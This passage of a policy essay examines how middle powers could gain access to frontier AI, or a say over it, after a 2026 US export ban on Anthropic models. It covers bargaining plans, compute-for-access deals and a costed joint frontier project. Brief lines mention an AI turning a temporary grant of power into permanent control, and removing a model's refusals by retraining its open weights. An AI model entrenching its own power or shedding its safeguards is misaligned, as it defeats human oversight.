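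The G7 summit in France gave the allies a chance to complain in person. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that on 15 June several delegations discussed wider access for "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick. Two days later French President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, according to *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). The leaders' lunch with AI executives that day produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

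Washington lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and government agencies, all of them American. On 30 June it removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter gave as the reason Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. An American official gave Axios a similar account. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency judged their first changes inadequate. The engineers made further fixes, and one agency head after another approved them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),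 a new filter blocked, in over 99 per cent of cases, the technique that Amazon had found.

These accounts come from the two parties to the dispute, and both had reasons to tell the story this way. The government would not want to admit that it had given in to foreign pressure, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed good relations with Washington. But the order in which access returned supports their accounts. The government could choose which organisations received Mythos, and it chose American ones first. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell American users of Fable from foreign ones, so Fable's return to the rest of the world is weak evidence that Washington had listened to its allies. Before the ban was lifted, American officials had indicated that any reversal would probably apply to everyone rather than to Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject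 UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

There was also plenty of pressure at home. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded a reversal. Investors had reason to worry too, because the value of American AI companies depends on selling their best models around the world (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Foreign customers may therefore have mattered more than foreign governments, though no official has said so publicly. Allied protests most likely had little or no effect on the decision. The G7 conversations may have made officials more willing to settle quickly, but no public evidence shows that they did.

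The allies did not recover all the access they had lost. On 3 July it was still unclear when they would get Anthropic's restricted models, and the European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). By September Anthropic had replaced both models and offered the new Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

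This is good evidence for the spectator view, but only on a narrow point. The allies were asking for access, and nobody tried to change how fast Anthropic trained its models or what it trained them to do. The order did lead to stronger safeguards on a frontier model, but Amazon and American agencies brought that about. The allies also relied on persuasion. In late June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. They had something Washington wanted, and there is no public sign that they asked for access to the models in return. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a country with a chokepoint made its cooperation conditional.

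### What would refute the view

Supporters of the spectator view disagree about why other states are weak, so different evidence would disprove each version. Amadori and colleagues think that a middle power acting alone is powerless because of its position in the race, however well it prepares. Their argument would fail if AI leads did not compound, or if a single middle power delayed or redirected frontier development for long enough to change the outcome.

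Leicht thinks middle powers could do better. In an earlier essay, *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, he wrote that much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada were "leaving options in AI strategy on the table". His view that they are spectators today would be wrong if a middle power, at its present strength, got an American or Chinese developer to train its models differently and kept that change in place when the developer's government objected. A much stronger Europe doing the same in ten years would support his advice.

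A British exemption in June would not have refuted either of them, because it would have changed only who could use the models. It would have shown that an ally can sometimes get access by asking, a weaker claim that still matters to countries that depend on American AI.

Neither argument implies that other countries have no effect on the race, since some supply its chips and capital. To refute the view, a government would have to give or withhold such a contribution to get a change that Washington or Beijing would not otherwise have made.

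## The view that other states can bargain for access and a say

In June 2026 American allies asked Washington for access without visibly offering anything in return or making any threat. People who hold the bargaining view think this was a mistake. American developers need foreign factories, data-centre sites, capital and customers, and the US government wants allies against China. A state that provides any of these could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to the best models or a say in their safeguards.

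Customers are the most widely shared of these assets, but they may also be the weakest. American developers rely on foreign sales. Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the White House, argued in a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026) that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by Washington. But Leicht's *Cut Off* (2026) points out that AI differs from ordinary software, where another customer costs the seller almost nothing. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips, so a developer short of compute can do without some markets. Both points can hold, because American companies need foreign customers as a group but could manage without those of almost any single country.

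### Davidson's two-stage plan

The most ambitious plan is in Davidson's essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in May 2026. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence, after which the United States might produce up to 99 per cent of the world's output. But he thinks that China could still win, and that the United States therefore needs help from countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He proposes that these countries provide that help and make sure they get something in return.

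In the first stage, these countries try to keep as much economic and military power as they can while AI improves very quickly. Above all, they insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they host secure data centres, invest in AI companies once those companies go public, and support American foreign policy. They also use American AI so widely that a developer would lose a lot of money by cutting them off.

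Davidson hopes that access alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI needs factories, workers, expertise and established customers to create much value, and most of these are outside the United States. If several developers compete on price, much of the profit could go to the owners of these other assets. This hope is weaker if one developer dominates the market, or if AI and robots eventually replace the workers and expertise too.

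The countries also need an alternative in case the United States refuses, and Davidson thinks only China can provide one. If China offered them access and the United States did not, the countries would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. He discusses extreme guarantees for a later stage, which would let allies seriously harm the United States if it broke the deal.

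The second stage is a fallback if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would first demand a slowdown. Davidson expects Washington to refuse if it thinks the risk of losing control of AI is low, and he sees a pause as only a delay in any case. Middle powers would therefore also demand that developers design superintelligence to refuse to help the United States or China attack them or take away their sovereignty.

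Davidson's optimistic argument is that the United States would give up little by making this promise. It could still grow rich and defend itself, and it has no great wish to conquer its allies. But the promise would be hard to make binding, because a future president could order developers to retrain the system or build another one without the restriction. To rule that out, the United States would have to hand political and military power permanently to an AI, which many Americans would consider insane. To verify the promise, inspectors would have to judge whether the system could defeat every person and every other AI that might try to overrule it, as well as examine how developers had trained it.

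A revised version of the essay suggests a commitment of only two years. This might cover a period in which AI improves itself through better software alone. After that, developers would need more chips, and the chip suppliers would regain their influence. But a reader of Davidson's first draft had pointed out that a sufficiently capable AI could turn a temporary handover into a permanent one. If so, the shorter commitment would require almost as much trust.

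The two stages also involve different negotiating partners. A company can sign a contract for access, but it can't promise that the American armed forces will leave another country alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other states about powerful AI, focuses on the government for this reason.

Davidson suggests smaller demands that middle powers could make now. They could ask to see the rules that developers write for the behaviour of AI used in the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. If Washington agreed, middle powers would have influenced the direction of AI. These demands are also much more realistic than one for an irrevocable restriction on superintelligence.

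The plan could slow AI development or speed it up. Middle powers might eventually get a slowdown, but until then they would give American developers more compute and money. Davidson himself lists faster AI development among the possible downsides, because the plan requires governments to recognize the importance of superintelligence. Some readers of the first draft objected more fundamentally. One thought that middle powers should fight for a long ban instead, and another feared that playing the superpowers off against each other would lead to chaos.

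### Trading data centres for access

Leicht thinks middle powers cannot steer frontier development but can bargain for access to its results. Under his "compute-for-access" proposal, a country offers an American company cheap energy and quick permission to build a data centre. In return, the company guarantees the country access to the same models it sells in the United States. If the company breaks the contract, the host can cut off power to the expensive data centre. If Washington tries to restrict access, the company has a reason to lobby against the restriction.

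In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years would be a good basis for such a deal. He would rather negotiate with companies than with Washington, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. Britain's technology deal with the United States ran into trouble after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. But companies can back out too, as OpenAI partly did with its planned British data centres.

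Leicht knew of no existing deal that contained the guarantee he wants, and even a deal that included it would have limits. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for everyone, a guarantee of equal access would not have helped foreign customers, because all customers lost access equally. For restricted models such as Mythos, Leicht thinks host countries would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China.

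That last condition could instead give the United States influence over the countries seeking access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that Washington can restore access selectively and demand concessions in return, such as security commitments or less technological cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has accepted terms of this kind. A country may therefore get the models it wants while the United States gains more control over that country's policies. Trading compute for access does not guarantee any influence over how developers train their models, and it could speed up their work if it relieves a shortage of compute.

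### Bargaining for better terms

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say that middle powers do not control whether or how AI gets built, and that they should compete at adopting it well in their governments and companies. To do this, these countries would secure reliable access, reform public services so that they can use AI, and support citizens if income moves from workers to the owners of capital and from their own economies to the countries that build AI. They would also find a bottleneck, something that AI needs before it can produce real economic gains.

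Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* (2025) explains why a bottleneck could help in a negotiation. As intelligence becomes cheaper, the other things needed to use it become more valuable. An AI may design a better drug or machine, but somebody still has to test and manufacture it. If the United States is only slightly ahead of China, it may want German or Japanese factories on its side, and may offer model access and military protection in exchange. This strategy could get countries with such factories a better deal, but it would strengthen one side in the race without changing what that side builds.

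Brookings wants middle powers to make more decisions together. Under its "modular sovereignty" proposal, they would share the cost of large projects such as training runs and computing centres, while each country controlled how it used the results. They would also promise to buy from one another's companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 1% of that would be about twice the €10 billion of public money available for the EU's AI gigafactories. Such purchases could influence the direction of industrial AI but would not give the buyers a say over frontier models. Brookings opposes using chip supplies to apply pressure and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint without threats.

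Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four paths, which countries can partly combine.

| Path | What the country does | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, with ASML's chipmaking machines | It has to guess which part will matter, then keep foreign buyers from taking it over |
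| Align | Commits to one superpower's technology in return for access and investment | The United Arab Emirates, with the United States | It has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other countries | The European Union | Members have to trust one another and keep to common decisions |
| Hedge | Combines foreign suppliers with some technology of its own | Japan | It needs a lot of expertise and may arouse suspicion on all sides |

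Chatham House cites Britain's loss of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, as a warning about specialisation. A country that had kept such a company might have had a direct say in frontier development. But Chatham House mostly recommends using these paths to obtain access, investment and protection from coercion. It says specialised countries, for instance, should trade what they make for long-term access to advanced models. Sharing comes closest to giving countries influence over the direction of frontier development, because a group can agree on common rules and negotiate with developers together. Even with sharing, Chatham House emphasises the defensive benefit that no member faces a superpower alone.

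*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, recommends "balanced interdependence", in which countries in a small group make different parts of the same product. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies specialise in different steps of making optical components for advanced AI chips. If each country needs the others, none can easily bully the rest. Liu warns that using a supply as a weapon can destroy its value. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers.

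Liu expects these coalitions to help shape global AI development, but the mechanism mainly protects them from coercion. It doesn't explain how a coalition would get a developer to train a model differently. Power in the AI supply chain is also far from balanced today, so the countries with the most power would have to accept a less favourable arrangement.

### When a threat works

Many of these deals need no threat because both sides gain. A country needs a threat when it wants something Washington would prefer to refuse. For the threat to work, carrying it out must hurt the United States more than the country making it, Washington must believe it, and it must come before American companies can do without what the country supplies. Chipmaking countries look best placed to meet these conditions, although the Netherlands has so far restricted exports mainly at Washington's request.

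Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, argues that a Dutch threat would fail because the Netherlands has more to lose. ASML makes less than 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe, and it builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. American law lets Washington control foreign products made with American technology. The United States can also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* notes that many European governments and companies run on American cloud services. This reliance gives Washington another possible counter-threat.

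A milder threat might harm the Dutch less. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* suggests that they could make their help with export controls on China conditional. ASML might then gain Chinese sales rather than lose American ones. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the think tank Bruegel likewise argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. Casteels replies that Washington negotiates with the Dutch government rather than with Europe as a whole, and that it could try to impose the controls through US law. The milder threat still has some value, because imposing the controls that way would be harder than working with a willing ally.

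Whether a threat works also depends on how much the country asks for. Suppose, for illustration, that a supply cut would cost the United States $100 billion and that Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of one. Removing that risk is then worth about $10 billion. Washington might accept equal commercial access for allies, which could even earn American companies money. It would refuse to pause frontier training if it thought the pause would cost more than $10 billion. A threat strong enough to win access may therefore be far too weak to change the pace of AI development. This may be one reason most bargaining proposals ask for access.

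The example also shows why a threat has to be believable. If carrying it out would ruin the country that made it, Washington will put the chance of that happening well below 10 per cent. Davidson's threat to turn to China has this weakness, especially for countries that rely on American military protection. China would also have to keep offering good enough models. In *Import Imperatives* (2026), Leicht doubts that China would keep releasing its best models openly once other countries depended on them.

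Under Leicht's less dramatic alternative, a country could buy from several American developers, run its most sensitive systems in its own secure data centres, and help keep a weaker developer such as Mistral in reserve. This wouldn't replace frontier AI, but it would make a cut-off less painful and so make bad terms easier to reject. Washington may resist even this. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) explains that a state which controls a chokepoint tries to stop its customers from finding other suppliers, because it loses power when they do. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that warns members of Pax Silica against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

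States can also make a threat believable by joining forces. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models the dispute over Greenland as a game in which the United States chooses between partnership and pressure, and Denmark chooses whether to accept or resist. Under its assumed payoffs, Denmark gives in to pressure when it is alone and can resist only with outside support. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington could break up a coalition by offering its members separate deals. To stay together, each member would have to value the group's future help more than the deal it was offered.

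China's use of its rare-earth supplies suggests that preparation helps too. According to *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025), Beijing introduced the necessary export controls gradually between August 2023 and April 2025. When it cut supplies, Washington could see that the threat was real. Trump soon lowered tariffs and allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chips again. The timing fits the theory, though Washington also had commercial reasons to allow the chip sales. A middle power could prepare its controls in the same way, but it would lack China's ability to absorb retaliation.

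Middle powers that could cut off supplies have reason to bargain early. A cut hurts most at the start, and it encourages the target to find a replacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that governments in America, Europe and Asia are already supporting new chip factories. Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, adds that the United States has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut its allies out. But governments are least likely to risk a confrontation while AI still seems a distant concern, and by the time they are frightened enough to act, their threat may be weaker.

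Leicht replies that an ally can keep improving what it supplies, and that the United States may be too busy racing China to overtake all its allies in manufacturing at once. This is plausible as long as factories take years to build, but less so if AI and robots make industrial growth much faster. In that case, an ally could lose the ability to enforce a promise it had obtained earlier. Data centres already built on the ally's territory would give a company some reason to keep its word, but they might matter little to a government that had superintelligence.

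## The view that other states should build frontier models together

Some writers argue that middle powers will be secure only when they own a frontier model, because a country that bargains for access still depends on somebody else's promise. They think these countries should build one together because none of them can afford it alone. The fullest statement of this view is the November 2025 Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Seven months later, in *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimated that such a project might cost far more than the Blueprint suggests, and he thinks a cheaper version would be close to useless.

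### The Blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that relies on American or Chinese models gives foreigners the power to copy its data, degrade its service or cut it off, but that it falls behind economically and militarily if it avoids those models. The Blueprint compares four strategies for dealing with this dilemma.

| Strategy | Distance from the frontier | Independence | Cost |
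|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak, because the supplier can refuse service | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open-weight models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Back a national champion | Behind, because each country works separately | Partial, since foreigners may own much of the company | High for each country |
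| Build together | At the frontier, if members pool resources and choose their research well | Strong, with guaranteed access and joint control | Shared |

The comparison favors the fourth strategy, a joint project, because it assumes the project succeeds, whereas the faults of the first three are well known from countries that already follow them. A joint project that fell short would be much like a national champion with more owners. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that all four strategies need American chips in practice.

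They think the project is feasible partly because existing and planned machines in Europe and its partner countries could probably produce frontier models within a few years, although keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. They count on Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, and on five EU gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. Networks could link some of these sites to train one model together.

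The partnership would recruit researchers by paying well and offering an alternative to secretive companies that many of them distrust. Its members would share the cost of having experts label data, and their industries might license data that no American developer has.

Abecassis and colleagues propose to compete without matching American spending. They would put part of the money into new methods that depend less on scale, and would aim for reliable systems that hospitals, banks and governments could trust. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that this can work, because both spent less and achieved results "below but comparable to frontier models". But those companies show that a developer can follow the frontier for less money, and the Blueprint is meant to help its members stop being followers. The Blueprint argues that the project would still be worthwhile if it missed the frontier,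 because it would bring back talent and leave useful data and infrastructure behind.

### Leicht's price

Leicht wrote his essay just after the American cut-off of June 2026. He argues that a country needs its own frontier model at almost any price if frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and no ally can rely on Washington to supply them. Leicht has doubts about both conditions and still prefers access deals, but he thinks the evidence for this worst case is growing.

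Leicht warns against relying on the low training costs cited for some Chinese models, which cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute for experiments, for the later stages of training and for running its own AI agents, which already do much of the work inside the leading companies. A new project would save some compute because it would have few customers at first. Leicht's best guess is that it would need about as much as one major American developer has scheduled, or some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts.

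| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Temporary compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing developers | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht rounds this to $500 billion and says his figures could be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. Some of the details are inconsistent. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion over four years at the $5–8 million a year he would pay them. Errors of this size hardly matter because chips and data centres make up more than half the total. A finance ministry would find the $80 billion for public support the strangest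 item. Leicht himself describes it as a package of bribes, and it would pay for cheaper electricity, compensation for regions that host data centres, and "AI dividends" for people the project harms.

The Blueprint's figures look much smaller because they cover only one training run and one computing cluster. The Blueprint estimates $6.6 billion for a single training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the largest cluster that year. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier developer needs several of each. They write of "tens of billions" for infrastructure, which is still several times less than Leicht's estimate.

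Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on American protection. Europe would provide most of the money, Canada would provide researchers, and Canada and Australia would provide sites for data centres. The members would own a company run like an American laboratory, and each would appoint a senior official to deal with the company. Existing developers such as Mistral would supply teams but not the leadership, since Leicht thinks they have lost credibility with the best researchers.

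He considers American pressure a greater danger than the engineering problems. Washington could approach members one by one and offer each of them data centres and exemptions from export controls if it left. To prevent this, he would have members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. A government that left early would also lose its share of a company that might become very valuable. These terms would make leaving expensive, but governments would also be more afraid to join, particularly if they expected to lose the next election.

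Leicht says readers who accept his premises can treat the essay as a plan, while others can read it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that defeats an idea by showing what it would require. On the second reading, a country that wants sovereign frontier AI has to ask cautious governments to spend $500 billion on a technical bet they consider speculative, while their main ally tries to stop them. This reading concludes that no cabinet will agree, so talk of sovereignty at a fraction of the price is "theatre". Leicht predicts that "none of this will happen", but ends by asking whether a serious government wouldn't launch the project anyway.

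### The cost in proportion

Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. That is about 0.5 per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $25 trillion. NATO members long promised to spend four times that share, 2 per cent, on defence. Canada would have to spend more than 5 per cent of its output to fund the project alone, which supports both proposals' claim that no single middle power can do this. The EU accounts for over four-fifths of the group's economy, so the decision would rest mainly with European treasuries.

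Five American companies expected to spend $700 billion or more in 2026, an average of about $140 billion each. The 29 countries in Leicht's core coalition would together spend slightly less than that average per year. Leicht cautions that such comparisons mislead, because American companies build data centres to serve billions of users and the project would at first serve hardly any. Even so, the coalition would be paying for one competitor among several, and its American rivals could raise their budgets in response.

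European governments have agreed to a much smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The laboratory has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years. At the mid-2026 exchange rate, €1 billion was about $1.1 billion, and Leicht's project would cost roughly 440 times that.

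The states also plan to contribute 100 million hours of chip time a year from public computers. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 0.4 per cent of the 3 million in Leicht's plan. At an illustrative $3 an hour, the private money and the public compute would together come to less than $500 million a year, also about 0.4 per cent of Leicht's annual budget.

EFAI also has a different purpose. Telecompaper describes it as a laboratory for frontier models, but the founding governments speak of going "Beyond Large Language Models" and of research too long-term for private investors. This resembles the Blueprint's exploratory research without its large training runs. Leicht dismissed the approach six months before the launch. He expects unconventional research to produce results only after American companies have built superintelligence, and thinks that if a better method exists,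 a developer with huge amounts of compute will probably find it first. His second point is stronger, because it usually takes large experiments to show that a new idea in AI works. But a small laboratory with $500 million a year is more likely to discover something by researching neglected ideas than by building a weak copy of an American model.

Europe's gigafactories would add more compute. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives per-site ranges that total 220,000 to 600,000 chips. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports at least 100,000 chips per site, or 700,000 in all. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of Leicht's 3 million, and industrial consortia rather than a single frontier project would run the sites. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that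 only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened in July 2026.

### Where the other developers stand

Mistral is the strongest existing candidate for a European champion. It released the weights of its Large 4 model on 29 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters. Mistral trained it in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The company's cluster draws 10 megawatts, and Leicht's project would need at least 500 times as much power.

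Mistral's Large 4 is good for its budget. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code, it scored 41 per cent, about the same as GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral also published a blind comparison of coding work, in which graders preferred Large 4 to each of three Chinese open-weight models but chose it over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22 per cent of the time.

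Large 4 does less well on broader tests. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it tenth of 23 models on its general intelligence index, behind the leading Chinese open-weight models. Mistral's own chart of one cybersecurity index puts two Chinese models ahead of Large 4, although a Mistral executive told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Large 4 got the top score on one cybersecurity test, but Maier points out that several leading American models scored near zero there because they refused to do the task. Mistral has closed much of the gap with China's open-weight developers in coding, but it has not reached the American frontier in anything that these tests measure fairly.

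Other middle-power developers have moved away from the frontier. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September 2026, which regulators have yet to approve. The deal's reported value is $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Cohere says the merged company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Germany's Schwarz Group is contributing €500 million and computing power. This looks like the kind of transatlantic alliance that Leicht has in mind. But Cohere sells to companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines, and Aleph Alpha has given up frontier models for software that puts AI to use, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

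The same article reports that investors valued Mistral at over €21 billion (about $24 billion) in September, nearly all of what Leicht set aside to buy half the sector. Investors evidently see a good business in models behind the frontier, partly because of the fear of another cut-off. Mistral's executive told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask above all for "business continuity".

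Leicht doubts that such companies solve the strategic problem. He calls them fast-followers, developers that stay a steady distance behind the leaders. He argues that if the US government restricts access to the best models, followers can no longer study or imitate them, and a weaker model helps little when rivals have a much stronger one. If the government doesn't restrict access, a country can buy it. In both cases, the country gains little from a model of its own.

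This leaves out the case that has actually occurred, in which access was briefly interrupted and then restored with no guarantee for the future. To get through such an interruption, a country needs only the kind of reserve that Leicht recommends elsewhere, which Mistral can provide at a tiny fraction of the cost of his project. A reserve would not give the country any control over how American developers build their models. Leicht's argument is much stronger for a country that wants parity with the United States than for one that wants to survive an interruption.

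### Chips, people and time

A project to end dependence on American AI would still depend on American chips, and would have to begin by buying millions of them. Washington could easily stop the sales, because one American company supplies most of the chips and has many other customers. The EU's current plans have the same weakness. Its gigafactories may buy from European or "likeminded" suppliers, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*. AMD is also a founding partner of EFAI.

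Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped selling chips to the project, its members would stop supplying the machines and materials that American chip companies need. He expects Nvidia to lobby for the sales, since it wants more customers and would suffer badly if both sides cut off supplies. He is usually skeptical of such threats, but less so here, because Washington would only have to keep allowing a profitable trade and a whole coalition would stand behind the threat.

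The coalition's protection against American retaliation has two weaknesses. Without Japan and South Korea, it depends mostly on the Netherlands, which would bear much of the retaliation for the other members. It also works only while Americans believe that the project will fail, and Leicht comes close to admitting this when he says they might tolerate a project they dismiss. The closer the coalition came to the frontier, the more reason Washington would have to stop it. The friendly deals with AMD and Nvidia are weak evidence of how Washington would then react, because nobody there has reason to fear a laboratory with 11,400 chips.

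Hiring presents a similar problem. Leicht wants most of the engineers to come from leading American laboratories, partly because they would bring those companies' methods with them, which he calls a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. This works less well every year, since laboratories now share less internally and leave more of the work to AI agents. Access to those agents is also limited. Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing frontier language models, so a newcomer might have to start with worse tools than its rivals. Abecassis and colleagues rely more on the appeal of the mission. That might well attract a few eminent researchers, but several thousand engineers with valuable shares in American companies would also want competitive pay.

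Delay makes all of this worse. Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if everything went well, so a coalition that started in mid-2027 could deploy one in mid-2029. If the American AI leaders who expect superintelligence within three to five years are right, the project might arrive just before or just after the decisive moment. Europe is also behind the Blueprint's schedule, which had the gigafactories delivering chips by 2027. The Commission expects to choose the winning bids by early 2027, and operators then have up to 18 months from signature to begin, so the sites may open in the second half of 2028.

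If AI improves gradually, starting late matters less. The coalition could still catch up, sell its models in a large home market and recover some of the money. But being at the frontier would also be less decisive, which weakens the case for spending $500 billion to get there. The project makes most sense if progress is fast enough to make the frontier vital but slow enough for a newcomer to reach it.

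### A voice on safety or a third racer

If the coalition reached the frontier, its members would have secure access to frontier models, which would meet Leicht's main concern. Abecassis and colleagues think a successful partnership would also help write the international rules for AI. They expect it to push other developers to behave responsibly, because researchers who care about safety would have somewhere else to work.

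There is some evidence that building frontier models would give other states more influence. Washington negotiates over AI with Beijing, which has strong developers, and in June it gave little time to allies that had none. But China also has rare earths, nuclear weapons and the world's second-largest economy, so its AI models may have little to do with Washington's willingness to negotiate. American developers already compete for researchers on their reputation for safety, and it isn't obvious how much another employer would change.

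Owning a frontier developer would also change what the coalition's governments want. Under Leicht's plan, treasuries would own most of a company that had cost them $500 billion, and voters would expect a return. Finance ministers might then be poor advocates for slowing down. European leaders already speak like competitors, even without a frontier developer. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, French President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate and could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies pledged there to speed up AI development in Europe, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

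Being based in Europe does not guarantee that a developer will be cautious, either. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but Maier points out that anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals with further training. Mistral is a private company competing for customers, and a public project with other priorities might decide differently. For example, Leicht expects his version of such a project to avoid addictive consumer products because it would not need their revenue. The coalition could influence the direction of AI in this way, but only in its own models unless rivals chose to copy them.

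A third racer could also make restraint harder for the other two. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If there are two rivals and the payoffs stay the same, holding back is a losing choice when either rival races. If each rival independently holds back with probability *p*, the chance that both do is *p*². The state should then hold back only if *p*² is above one in nine, so *p* must be above one in three. For a state that scores defeat at −100, the required confidence that each rival will hold back rises from about 93 per cent to 96 per cent.

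The calculation assumes that the newcomer decides independently. A coalition could instead promise from the start to stop whenever the United States and China both did, and let inspectors into its data centres to verify that it had stopped. If the other two believed the promise, the coalition would not make an agreement harder to reach. Neither the Blueprint nor Leicht's essay includes such a commitment, and the investors in Leicht's plan would have reason to resist one.

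The effect on pace also depends on how far the project gets. An attempt on Leicht's scale would compete with American developers for scarce chips and hire away some of their best people, which might slow them a little at first. It would also give chipmakers a reason to expand and give Washington a new rival to cite when it argues for speed. If the project succeeded, another developer would be pushing the frontier forward. EFAI is too small to have most of these effects, but it intends to work through open science. If it finds a better method and publishes it, the developers with the most compute, most of which are American, will be best placed to use it.

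## The view that a coalition could force a halt

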